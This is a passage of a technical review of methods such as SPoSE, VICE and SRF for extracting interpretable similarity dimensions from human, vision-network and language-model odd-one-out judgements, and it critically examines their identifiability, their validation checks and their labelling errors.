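This formula is a softmax. If the similarity is 2 for dog and wolf and 0 for the other two pairs, people should pair the dog with the wolf in 7.39 / (7.39 + 1 + 1) = 79% of cases.

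Training adjusts the weights to minimise

−Σ log P(chosen pair) + λ Σ xᵢₖ

The first sum runs over all triplets and is small when the model gives the actual choices a high probability. The second sum is an L1 penalty, the same kind that keeps most feature strengths at zero in a sparse autoencoder. The researcher chooses the λ with which the model best predicts choices outside the training set.

The penalty also limits the number of dimensions, because merging nearly identical dimensions reduces it. If an object has a weight of 1 on each of two such dimensions, a single dimension with a weight of √2 contributes the same similarity, and the penalty falls from 2λ to 1.41λ. A penalty on squared weights would not have this effect, since 1² + 1² = (√2)². Merging removes duplicates, but it can also combine two different properties that happen to belong to nearly the same objects.

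The 2019 study fitted SPoSE to 1.45 million human choices about the THINGS objects. It started with 90 dimensions, discarded those with tiny weights and kept 49. A typical object had nonzero weights on 14 of them. To test the result on new combinations, the researchers chose 48 objects from different categories and retrained the model without any triplet that contained two of them. The predicted similarities among the 48 objects correlated at 0.90 with the similarities measured from people's choices.

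The dimensions were less stable than the predictions. Eleven further runs on the same data, from different random starting points, gave between 47 and 50 dimensions. Any two runs had about 39 in common, counting a correlation of at least 0.8 as a match, so around ten dimensions in each run had no close counterpart in the other.

### VICE

In *VICE*, Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues (2022) replaced two parts of SPoSE that they considered arbitrary. The first was the L1 penalty, which shrinks large weights as well as small ones and amounts to assuming that the weights on a dimension follow an exponential distribution. The actual weights looked different, with many at or near zero and the rest spread over a wide range.

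VICE, short for variational interpretable concept embeddings, therefore uses a spike-and-slab prior. A prior describes which weights are plausible before the data come in. This one mixes two bell curves centred on zero, a narrow one for objects to which the dimension does not apply and a wide one for objects to which it does:

p(x) = π N(0, σ²spike) + (1 − π) N(0, σ²slab)

Here π is the share of the narrow curve. The default widths are 0.25 and 1, and each curve has a share of one half.

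The second change is in how VICE chooses which dimensions to keep. In SPoSE, the researcher picks a cut-off. VICE estimates an average and an uncertainty for every weight, so it can count the objects whose weight on a dimension has at least a 95% probability of being above zero. It removes the dimension if there are five or fewer such objects. Training stops when the number of dimensions has stayed the same for a long period, such as 500 passes through the data.

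On the same THINGS choices, VICE kept 44 dimensions on average and SPoSE 52. Their accuracy on new triplets was almost identical, at 63.8% and 63.7%. For a set of 36 foods, VICE kept 5 dimensions and SPoSE 16, again with similar accuracy. VICE was also more consistent across runs, with about 87% of its THINGS dimensions having a close match in other runs, compared with 81% for SPoSE. Mahner and colleagues later used VICE on the choices they computed from VGG-16.

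Muttenthaler and colleagues also derived a formula for how many triplets are enough. For m objects, d dimensions and the settings they suggest, it is

n ≥ 50 × (md log 5 + log 1000)

With 1,854 objects and 44 dimensions, the formula gives about 6.6 million triplets, more than the 4.7 million human choices now available. It is deliberately cautious, and VICE predicts well with fewer triplets. Even if the condition holds, it guarantees only that accuracy on new triplets will be close to accuracy on the training data, not that the dimensions are the right ones.

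### SRF

SPoSE and VICE both need odd-one-out choices. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*, introduced a method, SRF, that works from any similarity matrix without negative entries. It looks for a table W of non-negative weights, with one row per item and one column per dimension, such that

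S ≈ WWᵀ

Each entry of WWᵀ is the dot product of two items' weights. SRF minimises the squared difference between these entries and the corresponding similarities, ignoring unmeasured pairs.

For odd-one-out data, SRF bases a pair's similarity on the share of triplets in which people kept the pair together, adjusted to allow for small samples. If people did so in c of m triplets, the similarity is (c + 1) / (m + 2). A pair that people kept together in three out of three triplets therefore gets a similarity of 0.8 rather than 1.

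SRF chooses the number of dimensions by hiding some entries of the matrix and checking how well each candidate number predicts them. This check can fail because a matrix with few dimensions is highly redundant. For 1,854 objects and 35 dimensions, about 64,000 of the 1.7 million pairs can be enough to determine all the others if there is no noise. When the visible entries already determine the hidden ones, too many dimensions can predict them as well as the right number does. SRF therefore uses only a sparse sample of the pairs for this step.

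Mahner and colleagues tested SRF on simulated data with known dimensions. When they gave it the correct number of dimensions, it recovered them accurately as long as each item had high weights on only a few, but less accurately as the weights spread over more. In separate tests, SRF estimated the number of dimensions more accurately than two standard methods, the scree test and parallel analysis.

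SRF also tolerated more noise than RSA when detecting which properties had gone into a simulated matrix. RSA compares one property with the whole matrix, where the other properties can hide it, while SRF separates the dimensions first. In this comparison, too, SRF received the correct number of dimensions.

These tests are useful because the right answer is known. However, every simulated matrix came from dot products of non-negative weights, sometimes with noise added, so the results show how SRF performs when its main assumption is true. Nobody knows whether that assumption holds for a person or a neural network.

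### The same similarities from different features

Non-negative weights and sparsity still leave some questions open. Suppose that three items have the features {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}, and that three other items have {d, e}, {d, f} and {d, g}. Counting shared features gives the same matrix for both sets:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Item 1** | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Item 2** | 1 | 2 | 1 |
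| **Item 3** | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The two sets are equally sparse, with two features per item and six weights of 1 in total. But only the second has a feature that all three items share. The first is an imperfect community, like the ball, the orange and the chilli, so degrees of similarity have not solved Goodman's problem here.

The extra preferences in each method do not help either. A preference for fewer dimensions favours the first set, which needs three features instead of four, even if the second is correct. The L1 penalty is the same for both sets because the weights in each add up to 6. It is lower for a third solution, (1.41, 0, 0), (0.71, 1.22, 0) and (0.71, 0.41, 1.15), whose weights add up to 5.62. This solution produces the same matrix, up to rounding, but matches neither set of features.

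SPoSE never compares an object with itself, so the 2s on the diagonal do not affect the fit. A single dimension on which all three items have a weight of 1 then fits just as well and halves the penalty. SPoSE would therefore report one common property, which is wrong for the first set.

Adding items can resolve the ambiguity. An item with only feature a would be similar to two of the three items in the first set, while an item with only feature d would be similar to all three in the second.

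### When non-negative dimensions are unique

Items with a single feature can also make the dimensions unique. If every dimension has at least one pure item, which has a weight on that dimension and no other, then all solutions with the same number of dimensions have the same dimensions, apart from their order.

Any other solution with the same dot products must be a rotation or reflection of the first, so the pure items, which are at right angles to one another, must remain so. Two lists of non-negative weights are at right angles only if they have no nonzero dimension in common. Since there are as many pure items as dimensions, each must still have a dimension to itself, and the rotation or reflection can only have reordered the dimensions.

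David Donoho and Victoria Stodden used a condition of this kind in a 2003 theorem about non-negative factorisations in general. In 2014, Kejun Huang, Nicholas Sidiropoulos and Ananthram Swami proved uniqueness under a weaker condition, which requires items to spread widely over the space of possible weights but doesn't require pure items. If there are r dimensions, each must have at least r − 1 items whose weight on it is exactly zero.

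Any unique solution must also meet a condition that Hans Laurberg and colleagues published in 2008. The items with weight on one dimension cannot all have weight on another dimension too. This is Goodman's companionship difficulty again. If every dog is an animal, one can rotate the "dog" and "animal" dimensions slightly without making any weight negative, so the solution is not unique.

For instance, suppose a poodle and a beagle each have a weight of 1 on both "animal" and "dog", and a cat has a weight of 1 on "animal" only. Rotating these weights by 45 degrees gives (0, 1.41) for each dog and (0.71, 0.71) for the cat. The dot products are unchanged, but the first dimension now applies only to the cat. The sum of the weights also falls from 5 to 4.24, so an L1 penalty would favour the misleading version.

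Mahner and colleagues prove that enough similarities determine the whole matrix, but their proof fixes the weights only up to a rotation and does not use the fact that they are non-negative. Their evidence that the dimensions are stable comes from repeated runs, with a reliability of 0.96 across 30 runs for the THINGS choices. This makes it unlikely that the dimensions depend on the starting point, but a method can reach the same wrong solution every time.

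### What choices alone determine

The results above assume numerical similarities. An odd-one-out choice among three items only shows that one pair is more similar than the other two pairs. With few items, many different arrangements fit the same comparisons. For example, points at 0, 1 and 3 on a line have the same order of distances as points at 0, 1 and 10.

With more items, there is less freedom in how they can be arranged. Matthäus Kleindessner and Ulrike von Luxburg proved in 2014 that if points fill a region of a space ever more densely, the order of all the distances eventually determines their arrangement, except for its position, orientation and overall size. Ery Arias-Castro later obtained similar results for comparisons among three items. These theorems assume that the number of dimensions is known and that the items really are points in such a space. Because they leave the orientation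 open, they don't identify which axes are meaningful.

Without these assumptions, choices do not determine the number of dimensions. Suppose a network gives each item two non-negative weights, x₁ and x₂, and chooses the pair with the largest dot product in each triplet. Squaring every dot product preserves their order, so the choices stay the same. But the squared values are dot products of three weights per item, x₁², √2 x₁x₂ and x₂². In the same way, 35 dimensions can become 630 without changing any choices.

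This applies directly to choices like those from VGG-16, where the pair with the largest dot product is always chosen. Human choices vary, and if the softmax formula is correct, their frequencies also show how much more similar one pair is than another. They don't show the overall level of similarity, because adding the same amount to all three similarities leaves the probabilities unchanged. A property that every object has to the same degree, such as being a physical object, therefore doesn't affect the choices, and the L1 penalty removes it.

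### Thirty-five dimensions or sixty-six

Mahner and colleagues applied SRF to the 4.7 million human choices about the THINGS objects and compared the result with the published SPoSE dimensions for the same data. SRF produced 35 dimensions, and SPoSE has 66.

| | SRF | SPoSE |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 35 | 66 |
| Accuracy on new triplets | 63.97% | 64.12% |
| Correlation with separate similarity ratings of 48 objects | 0.90 | 0.90 |

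Disagreement among people limits accuracy to about 67.67%, and both accuracies are a few points below that. Nearly doubling the number of dimensions improves accuracy by 0.15 percentage points.

People may use more than 35 properties, and some of the other 31 could be real. Accuracy over random triplets can't rule this out, because it is a very weak test for narrow categories. A dimension that applies to 20 of the 1,854 objects affects similarity only when a triplet contains at least two of them, which happens in about one triplet in 3,000. Even if a model got all of these triplets wrong without the dimension, its accuracy would fall by only 0.03 percentage points. SRF may have merged some real but narrow properties, or SPoSE may have split some broad ones.

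The number of dimensions also depends on the amount of data. SPoSE produced 49 dimensions from 1.45 million choices and 66 from 4.7 million, while its reported accuracy rose only from 63.7% to 64.1%.

Mahner and colleagues argue that small mistakes about the number of dimensions do little damage. Under certain assumptions, they show that using r dimensions when the true number is r* causes a relative squared error in the weights of at least

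(1 − (r / r*)^¼)²

For 66 instead of 35, this is only about 3%. But the formula gives the smallest possible error, so it can't show that the actual error is small.

How much this matters depends on how the dimensions are used. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* uses the 66 dimensions to calculate a similarity matrix for all the objects and compares it with brain recordings. Any set of dimensions that predicts the same choices would work equally well here.

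The figures of 35 and 66 reflect how finely each method divides the same judgements, not how many concepts people have. Dimensions derived from neural networks, including the 66 that Du and colleagues derived from language models, don't count concepts either. Comparing the number of dimensions for a model and a person therefore doesn't show whether they share the same concepts.

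## Vision networks: judgements computed from activations

Researchers can compute as many similarity judgements as they like from a network's activations, and examine the activations behind each one. Image classifiers are therefore convenient for testing whether recovered dimensions describe anything inside a network. Mahner and colleagues attempted this in detail with VGG-16, in a study published in its final form in 2025.

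An RSA correlation does not show which properties a network and people agree on. Mahner and colleagues therefore used the same odd-one-out task for people and the network, fitted dimensions to both sets of choices with the same method, and compared the dimensions.

### From activations to 70 dimensions

VGG-16 learned to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Its penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores, has 4,096 activations, none of them negative. The researchers chose this layer because it is closest to the network's output and because its similarities matched human ones best. They then took four steps:

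1. They recorded the activations for 24,102 photographs, 13 for each of the 1,854 THINGS objects.
2. They drew 20 million random triplets of photographs and computed the odd one out in each from dot products.
3. They fitted VICE to these choices, starting with 150 dimensions.
4. They repeated the fit from 32 random starting points and kept the run whose dimensions recurred most reliably in the other runs.

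To measure how well a dimension recurred, they used half of the images to find its best match in the other runs and the other half to calculate its correlation with that match. This stops a match that is good only by chance from raising the score.

The chosen run has 70 dimensions. The same procedure produced 68 dimensions from the 4.7 million human choices. SRF had produced 35 from those choices, and SPoSE 66.

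The 24,102 photographs form about 2.3 trillion triplets, and the sample contained roughly one in 117,000 of them. This was still enough to recover most of the similarity structure. A similarity matrix rebuilt from the 70 dimensions captured 84.03% of the variance in the original similarities between images, a correlation of about 0.92. The human dimensions captured 82.85% of the variance in a separate matrix for 48 objects, or 91.20% of the variance that could be explained given the noise in the human data.

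The 70 dimensions are therefore a good summary, using 70 numbers per image instead of 4,096. But they lose about a sixth of the variance, which could include distinctions that matter for some images.

### Visual and semantic dimensions

Two members of the laboratory rated every dimension as visual, semantic, a mixture of the two, or unclear, without knowing whether it came from people or a network. Visual dimensions, such as "round" and "green", describe how a thing looks, and semantic ones, such as "food-related", describe what it is. The raters agreed 81.86% of the time, and a third person settled the disagreements.

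Most of the human dimensions were semantic, while VGG-16 and four other networks had a much larger share of visual and mixed ones. The visual bias was even stronger in VGG-16's earlier layers. It was weaker but still present in CLIP, a network that learned to match images with text descriptions. Replacing the human raters with text embeddings gave a similar pattern.

Six of VGG-16's 70 dimensions and five of the 68 human ones were unclear. The raters also judged whether each dimension reflected one concept, several concepts or nothing they could interpret. Overall, they found VGG-16's dimensions less interpretable than the human ones.

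A network that sorts photographs by object can have mainly visual dimensions because its training only requires the right class. It can often identify the class from colour, shape and texture, without grouping objects by what they are for.

### Five checks on the dimensions

**Regression from activations.** VICE assigns weights only to the images used in the fit. To obtain weights for new images, the researchers used linear regression to predict each dimension from the 4,096 activations, with a penalty on large coefficients. If w is an image's weight on a dimension, ŵ the predicted weight and w̄ the average weight, the quality of the prediction is

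R² = 1 − Σ(w − ŵ)² / Σ(w − w̄)²

R² exceeded 75% for every dimension and 85% for most, so each dimension is close to a weighted sum of the network's activations.

This check could have failed, because squaring every dot product leaves the network's choices unchanged but gives dimensions such as x₁² and x₁x₂, which are not weighted sums of activations. The high R² values are evidence that VICE did not recover dimensions distorted in this way.

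If the penalty is the same for every dimension, regression explains the same overall share of the variance however the 70 dimensions are rotated, so the regression results are not evidence that these dimensions are the right ones. If W is the table of weights, E is the table of prediction errors and Q is a rotation, rotating the dimensions turns W into WQ and E into EQ, and neither table changes in total size. This is true even of a rotation that mixes "round" and "green" into a dimension that nobody could label.

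**Heat maps.** Grad-CAM highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. It uses gradients, which measure how much the output would change if an activation changed slightly. Researchers normally apply it to the output for a class such as "dog", but here they applied it to an image's predicted weight on a dimension. The highlighted regions fitted the labels that people had given. A heat map shows only where the relevant property is. If it highlights a flame, the dimension could depend on the flame's colour, brightness or shape.

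**Generated images.** The researchers also used StyleGAN-XL, a network that turns a list of random numbers into a realistic image. For each dimension they selected the highest-scoring of 100,000 generated images and adjusted the numbers behind them to minimise

−α ŵⱼ − β log pⱼ

Here ŵⱼ is the predicted weight on dimension j, and pⱼ is larger when that weight is high compared with the weights on other dimensions. The constants α and β set the balance between the two aims. The resulting images matched the labels. For example, a "round" dimension should yield pictures of round things. This is evidence only about the images with the very highest weights, because an image with a moderately high weight may have it for another reason.

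**Edited photographs.** Properties often occur together in photographs, so the researchers also changed one at a time, editing colours, backgrounds or the shapes of objects. The predicted weights mostly rose or fell as expected. These edits are better evidence than the heat maps of which property matters, because they separate colour or shape from the rest of the image. But they cover only a few examples, and the researchers chose which property to change in each.

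**Removing dimensions.** The researchers deleted one dimension at a time from the table of weights and recalculated the probability of each odd-one-out choice. A dimension is important for a triplet if deleting it changes the probability a lot. Across 10 million triplets, the most important dimension was usually semantic for people, while visual and mixed dimensions mattered more for VGG-16. This difference was larger than the difference between the two sets of dimensions themselves. People and the network often made the same choice based on different dimensions.

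In the fifth check, the researchers changed a summary of VGG-16's similarities, not the network itself, and calculated what the changed summary would predict.

### Why the checks are circular

The researchers calculated the judgements from the penultimate-layer activations. They also used a regression to predict the dimensions from these activations, and took the weights for the heat maps, the generated images and the edited photographs from that regression. The 84.03% figure also comes from comparing the dimensions with similarities between these activations. A good result shows that the dimensions are a faithful compression of the layer, but not whether anything after that layer uses them.

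All five checks could succeed for a property that a network does not use, as a hypothetical example shows. The network in the example has three units in its penultimate layer and sorts photographs into "animal" and "clothing".

| | Unit 1 (horse-shaped) | Unit 2 (shirt-shaped) | Unit 3 (striped) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Horse | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Striped shirt | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The score for "animal" is the activation of unit 1, and the score for "clothing" is the activation of unit 2. Unit 3 has no effect on either score.

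The dot product is 9 for the zebra and the shirt, 4 for the zebra and the horse, and 0 for the horse and the shirt, so the horse is the odd one out. With enough images, a researcher would find a "striped" dimension, which regression could predict perfectly from unit 3. Heat maps would highlight the stripes, generated images would be full of them, and painting over them would lower an image's weight on the dimension.

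Deleting the "striped" dimension would also have a large effect. If the fitted weights equal the activations in the table, the softmax formula gives a 99% probability of pairing the zebra with the shirt. Without "striped", that probability falls to 2%, and the most likely pairing is the zebra with the horse. However, switching off unit 3 in the network itself would not change any photograph's class scores.

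Every unit in a real network probably affects the next layer, but the activations can still change together in ways that have no effect on it. VGG-16's last layer computes 1,000 class scores from 4,096 activations, each score a weighted sum plus a constant. Because there are 3,096 more activations than scores, the activations can change in at least 3,096 independent directions without changing any score. The dot products give differences along these directions the same weight as any others.

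None of the five checks measures how far the 70 dimensions depend on such directions. All 70 dimensions could depend on differences that affect the class scores, which would be unsurprising in a layer trained for classification. Showing this would require evidence from the network's classifications rather than from similarities between its activations.

Circularity matters less for some other uses of the study. A researcher who only wants to know which properties make photographs similar in this layer doesn't need to know what the next layer does. The finding that VGG-16's similarities are more visual than human ones also doesn't depend on whether VGG-16 uses the dimensions.

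### The "animal" dimension and the cages

Some of the labels were wrong even as descriptions of the layer. The human and VGG-16 similarity matrices had an RSA correlation of 0.55, so they shared about 30% of their variance. When Mahner and colleagues matched individual dimensions, the best pair correlated at 0.80, and the correlations fell steadily across the other pairs. The overall agreement depended on many dimensions, with 40 of the network's needed to account for 95% of the variance that its matrix could explain in the human one.

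The researchers then compared matched dimensions by searching for images with a high weight on the human dimension and a low weight on the network's, and for images with the reverse pattern.

One pair of dimensions seemed to represent animals. The human dimension had consistently high weights for animals, but the network's dimension had very low weights for some animals and high weights for some non-animals, including natural objects, cages and mesh. In another pair, which seemed to represent string, the network's dimension also included objects that are not string-like, perhaps because it responds to thin, curvy shapes.

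Photographs of animals often contain cages or wire mesh, so a network could learn to associate the two. Both fur and mesh also have fine, repeated detail. The study doesn't test these explanations. Whatever the cause, someone who read the label "animal" would make wrong predictions about many images.

The labelling procedure made this mistake easy. For each dimension, the 12 participants saw a grid of 30 of the 24,102 images. The top row contained the images with the highest weights, and the other rows went down to about the top third. An animal with a very low weight would not appear in the grid, so the participants could not notice that the dimension missed it.

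The other checks had the same weakness. Generated images show what has an extremely high weight, and the edits tested properties that the researchers already expected to matter. None of these checks involved looking for animals with low weights or non-animals with high ones. The researchers could see the mistake only when they had a human dimension to compare with the network's. They conclude that common interpretability techniques made the dimensions seem more consistent than they were.

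A researcher can look for such mistakes without human similarity judgements, because many objects in THINGS already belong to categories such as "animal". For a dimension labelled "animal", the researcher can measure what share of the high-weight images show animals and what share of the animals have high weights. Both should be high if the label is right. If the high-weight images are mostly animals but leave out half of the animals, the dimension represents something narrower than "animal". If they include every animal but also many cages, it represents something broader.

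A dimension can also be meaningful when its label is wrong. VGG-16 may encode a coherent visual property that is common among animals and cages and has no short name in English. Comparison with the human dimension is a good test of whether the network has the human concept of an animal, but not of whether it has any concept.

### Dimensions that recur across 162 networks

A dimension that is an accident of one network or one run of the fitting method should rarely appear in other networks or runs. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) looked for dimensions that recur across 162 vision networks with different designs and training.

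They used 12 photographs of each THINGS object, 22,248 in total. Instead of generating odd-one-out choices, they calculated the similarity of images i and j directly from their penultimate activations zᵢ and zⱼ:

S(i, j) = exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

Similarity is 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The constant σ sets how fast it falls. The researchers chose σ separately for each network so that the resulting dimensions were stable and fitted the similarities well. They then factorised each matrix as S ≈ WWᵀ with non-negative weights, as SRF does, and used 50 dimensions for every network.

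To compare two networks, the researchers matched their dimensions one-to-one, choosing the pairs that gave the greatest total agreement. They measured agreement between two dimensions as the squared cosine of their weights across all the images. A dimension's universality score is its average agreement with its partners in the other 161 networks. Non-negative weights overlap somewhat by chance, so the researchers adjusted the scores for the agreement that remained after shuffling the images.

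The 8,100 scores ranged from almost zero to 0.54. Repeated runs on the same network set a practical ceiling of about 0.84, so even the most universal dimensions reached only 64% of it. In 80% of the networks, at least one dimension scored in the top quarter and at least one in the bottom quarter. Untrained networks, raw pixels and random noise all scored close to zero, so the fitting method doesn't create universal dimensions by itself.

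The choice of photographs also had a limited effect. The ranking of the networks was similar (correlation 0.81) on ObjectNet, which shows objects in cluttered scenes and from unusual angles.

Online workers then looked at the 64 images with the highest weights on each of 1,059 representative dimensions. They decided whether the images had an object or concept in common, a similar appearance, both or neither.

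| | Least universal | Most universal |
|---|---|---|
| Workers saw no common property | 78% | 4% |
| Share of variance in weights between object categories | about 29% | about 78% |

Among the most universal dimensions, 80% had a common object or concept, with or without a similar appearance. The second row of the table, which doesn't depend on the workers' opinions, shows that images of the same kind of object tend to have more similar weights on a universal dimension than on a model-specific one.

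The model-specific dimensions contributed just as much to the similarity matrices as the universal ones. When Mahner and colleagues removed a dimension and measured how much worse the fit became, the loss was almost unrelated to the dimension's universality, with a correlation of 0.01. Keeping only the universal dimensions because they are easy to interpret would therefore omit much of what makes images similar for a given network, including what distinguishes that network from others.

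It is less clear what makes a network's dimensions universal. Neither the number of parameters nor ImageNet accuracy was related to a network's average score. Among 64 networks trained on the same classification task, architecture had no statistically significant effect, and training on a much larger version of ImageNet made no measurable difference.

The training task mattered in one controlled comparison of networks with the same design and set of images. Networks trained to recognise objects and scenes developed more universal dimensions than those trained on geometric tasks or tasks such as removing noise from a picture.

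Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice explains universality. That is reasonable, but some of the comparisons were too small to rule out large effects. For example, among ten networks trained without labels, the averages for two families of training methods differed by 1.76 standard deviations, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

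The universal dimensions also matched biological vision better. Networks with higher scores better predicted both recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a brain area involved in recognising objects (r = 0.74), and human odd-one-out choices (r = 0.76). Within each network, the more universal half of the dimensions predicted 42% of human choices and the other half 37%, where guessing would give 33%. The gap is consistent, but even 42% is far below the upper limit of about 67% set by disagreement among people.

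*Universal dimensions of visual representation* (2025) examined more than 200,000 dimensions from networks with varied designs and reached a compatible result. It found shared dimensions at every depth, representing both simple image statistics and more semantic properties. Michael Bonner worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent, but their agreement makes it less likely that universal dimensions depend on the details of one method.

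Recurrence is good evidence that a dimension reflects something many networks learn from photographs. It doesn't solve the circularity problem, because all 162 networks could encode a property that their later computations ignore. It also doesn't guarantee a correct decomposition, because the method could mix nested features such as "dog" and "animal" in the same way for every network. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't recover concepts at several levels of abstraction or features in superposition.

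### Broad dimensions and similar objects

The photographs in THINGS are very diverse, which affects what the dimensions can describe. If a tenth of the objects were animals, only about one random triplet in a thousand would be all animals. Nearly all choices would depend on broad differences, such as between animals and tools, and very few on what distinguishes a horse from a donkey.

*A high-throughput approach for the efficient prediction of perceived similarity* introduced DimPred, a method for estimating human similarity judgements without asking people. It starts with the 49 SPoSE dimensions, which come from human choices rather than from a network. Linear regression predicts an object's weight on each dimension from a network's activations. DimPred then computes similarities from the predicted weights.

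DimPred works well on varied images. For 48 objects outside THINGS, the average prediction of eight good networks correlated at 0.898 with similarities measured from people's choices. On five sets of 120 images, one each of animals, cars, fruits, furniture and vegetables, no single network achieved a correlation above about 0.54.

DimPred usually did worse on these sets than ordinary RSA, which compares the raw activations without any dimensions. Across 53 networks and five sets, DimPred did better in only 73 of 265 comparisons. Compared with a version of RSA that gives each activation its own weight, it did better in 59.

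The raw activations therefore contain information about similar objects that the 49 dimensions leave out. An "animal" dimension helps separate a horse from a hammer, but it doesn't distinguish a horse from a donkey if both have a high weight on it.

The researchers blame the training data, which contain few comparisons within a category. They cite other work in which networks' activations predicted dimensions for a single category, objects that people can handle. One reviewer, whose comments appear with the article, thought the limitation was more fundamental, because a few dozen dimensions that mostly separate categories can't be expected to describe differences within them. The two explanations are compatible. More comparisons of similar objects would probably produce finer dimensions, but these would have to increase the total number or replace some of the broad ones.

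Another reviewer asked whether DimPred finds a human-like structure in the networks or imposes one on them, and suggested testing it on arbitrary dimensions. This is a serious concern because an unpenalized regression with 4,096 activations and only 1,854 images can usually fit any set of weights exactly. Good predictions for new objects make this explanation unlikely, since arbitrary weights would not carry over to them. But even a successful prediction shows only that the activations contain the information. The researchers replied that they meant DimPred mainly as a practical resource, not as evidence about how closely networks resemble people, and that they would consider a shuffling test.

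New dimensions fitted to a narrow set of images can still be hard to interpret. *Perceptual dimensions of wood materials* applied VICE to human similarity judgements of wood samples and obtained nine dimensions. One seemed to represent stripes and another turbulent patterns, but most looked like mixtures of several properties.

The explanation offered there is that the samples were too few and too similar. In a varied set, most images have a weight near zero on any given dimension, and the few with high weights clearly have something in common. Nearly every wood sample has some colour, grain and gloss, so few weights are near zero and the properties are harder to separate. Clear labels such as "food-related" may therefore depend a good deal on the variety of the THINGS photographs, and the same network could yield much less readable dimensions for photographs of wood.

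## Language models asked to judge similarity

Mahner and colleagues calculated VGG-16's similarity judgements from the same activations that they later used to check the result. A language model can answer similarity questions directly, so its answers and activations are separate evidence. But the answers may also depend on the wording of the question, the order of the items and the format of the reply. Before treating a structure as the model's own, a researcher needs to know how much of it stays the same when these details change.

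### Sixty-six dimensions from 4.7 million answers

Du and colleagues gave ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 the same 4.7 million triplets of THINGS objects that people had judged. ChatGPT-3.5 received each object's name and a short definition, and had to name the odd one out before explaining its choice. Gemini received three photographs side by side and had to give the position of the least similar object. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0.01, close to the minimum.

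They fitted SPoSE to each model's answers, dropped near-duplicate dimensions and kept the 66 with the largest total weights. They chose 66 to match the number of human dimensions, so the equal count is not a finding about the models.

| | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new choices | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Upper limit, from repeated questions | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
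| Correlation with measured similarities of 48 objects | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Objects placed in the correct one of 18 categories | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |
| Dimensions that were easy to interpret | 60 of 66 | 57 of 66 | 62 of 66 |

Most of the dimensions recurred when the researchers repeated the fit 20 times. For ChatGPT-3.5, 37 dimensions had an average correlation above 0.90 with their best match, and the least stable dimension averaged 0.51. Gemini's dimensions were less stable, with 31 above 0.80 and one at 0.22.

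The fit was worse for the models than for people. For people, accuracy was 3 percentage points below the upper limit, compared with 8 for ChatGPT-3.5 and 10 for Gemini. The models' choices therefore have some regularities that the dimensions don't capture. One possible cause is a bias toward a position, such as the left-hand photograph, which SPoSE can't represent because it ignores the order of the items.

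Du and colleagues repeated 1,000 questions between 14 and 25 times each. Even a perfect method could have predicted only about 65% of ChatGPT-3.5's individual answers. This limit is surprisingly low, because a model should give nearly the same answer each time at a temperature of 0.01.

To test for categories, the researchers held out one object, averaged the weights of the other objects in each category, and assigned the held-out object to the category with the nearest average. This shows that objects from the same human category tend to have similar weights, but not that the model's answers would produce those 18 categories without the human labels.

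Ten of the authors labelled the models' dimensions by looking at the 12 objects with the highest weights on each, and the lead authors chose the final labels. These labels have the same weakness as those for VGG-16, because nobody looked for animals with a low weight on an "animal" dimension. A newer Gemini model's labels for some of the same dimensions were often similar, but not always. For example, it described the dimension that the authors had called "grand/spectacular" as different kinds of watercraft, which would exclude a cathedral.

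About half of ChatGPT-3.5's dimensions (31) and 42 of Gemini's correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension. This threshold is lenient because two dimensions that correlate at 0.4 share only 16% of their variance. The models divided some categories more finely than people did, with separate dimensions for wild animals and livestock, or for frozen treats and hot drinks. People had dimensions for red, white and black that both models lacked. ChatGPT-3.5 received only definitions of the objects, which may not mention colour, so its lack of colour dimensions could be due to the definitions rather than the model. This explanation doesn't apply to Gemini, which received photographs.

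### The comparison with brain activity

Du and colleagues also compared the dimensions with brain scans of four people looking at photographs of natural scenes. The 66 dimensions have weights only for the THINGS objects, so the researchers had to estimate weights for the scenes. They fitted a regression to predict each dimension from the activations of CLIP, the network trained to match images with text, and applied it to the photographs of scenes.

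In an RSA comparison for each small region of the brain, ChatGPT-3.5's dimensions scored about 60% as high as the human dimensions, and Gemini's about 85%. In a second test, which used the dimensions to predict activity at each point in the brain, ChatGPT-3.5's reached 90% of the human score and Gemini's nearly matched it.

These results are about human brains and don't test the internals of either model. Suppose a program contained only a list of millions of human odd-one-out choices and looked up the answer to each question. SPoSE would recover the human dimensions from the program's answers, and these would match the brain scans as well as the dimensions recovered from people do.

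Using CLIP makes the comparison even less direct, because neither ChatGPT-3.5 nor Gemini processed the scene photographs and everything specific to an individual scene came from CLIP. Fitted mappings can also hide differences between networks. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) compared the similarity matrices of several vision networks before and after fitting each network to human choices about THINGS. Correlations between the networks' matrices were typically 0.2 to 0.5 before fitting and much higher afterwards.

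Even without such a mapping, two different structures can predict brain activity about equally well. Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, had people and five language models, including GPT-4.1, rate 766 words on ten properties, such as animacy and emotion. Both sets of ratings helped to explain, to a similar degree overall, how listeners' brain activity followed that of a person telling a story. But the two sets arranged the words in systematically different ways.

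### Three tasks, one model

If a model has one stable concept structure, different questions about the same concepts should reveal it. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, tested this with GPT-3 and 30 concepts, half of them tools and half reptiles or amphibians. They used three tasks:

- **Feature lists.** GPT-3 listed the features of each concept, then answered yes or no to whether each of the 30 concepts had each of the 580 features.
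- **Triplets.** GPT-3 chose which of two words was more similar in meaning to a third.
- **Pair ratings.** GPT-3 rated the similarity of every pair from 1 to 7.

The researchers turned each set of answers into a three-dimensional map of the concepts. They did the same with human answers, then measured how much of the variance in the distances on one map could be explained by another map.

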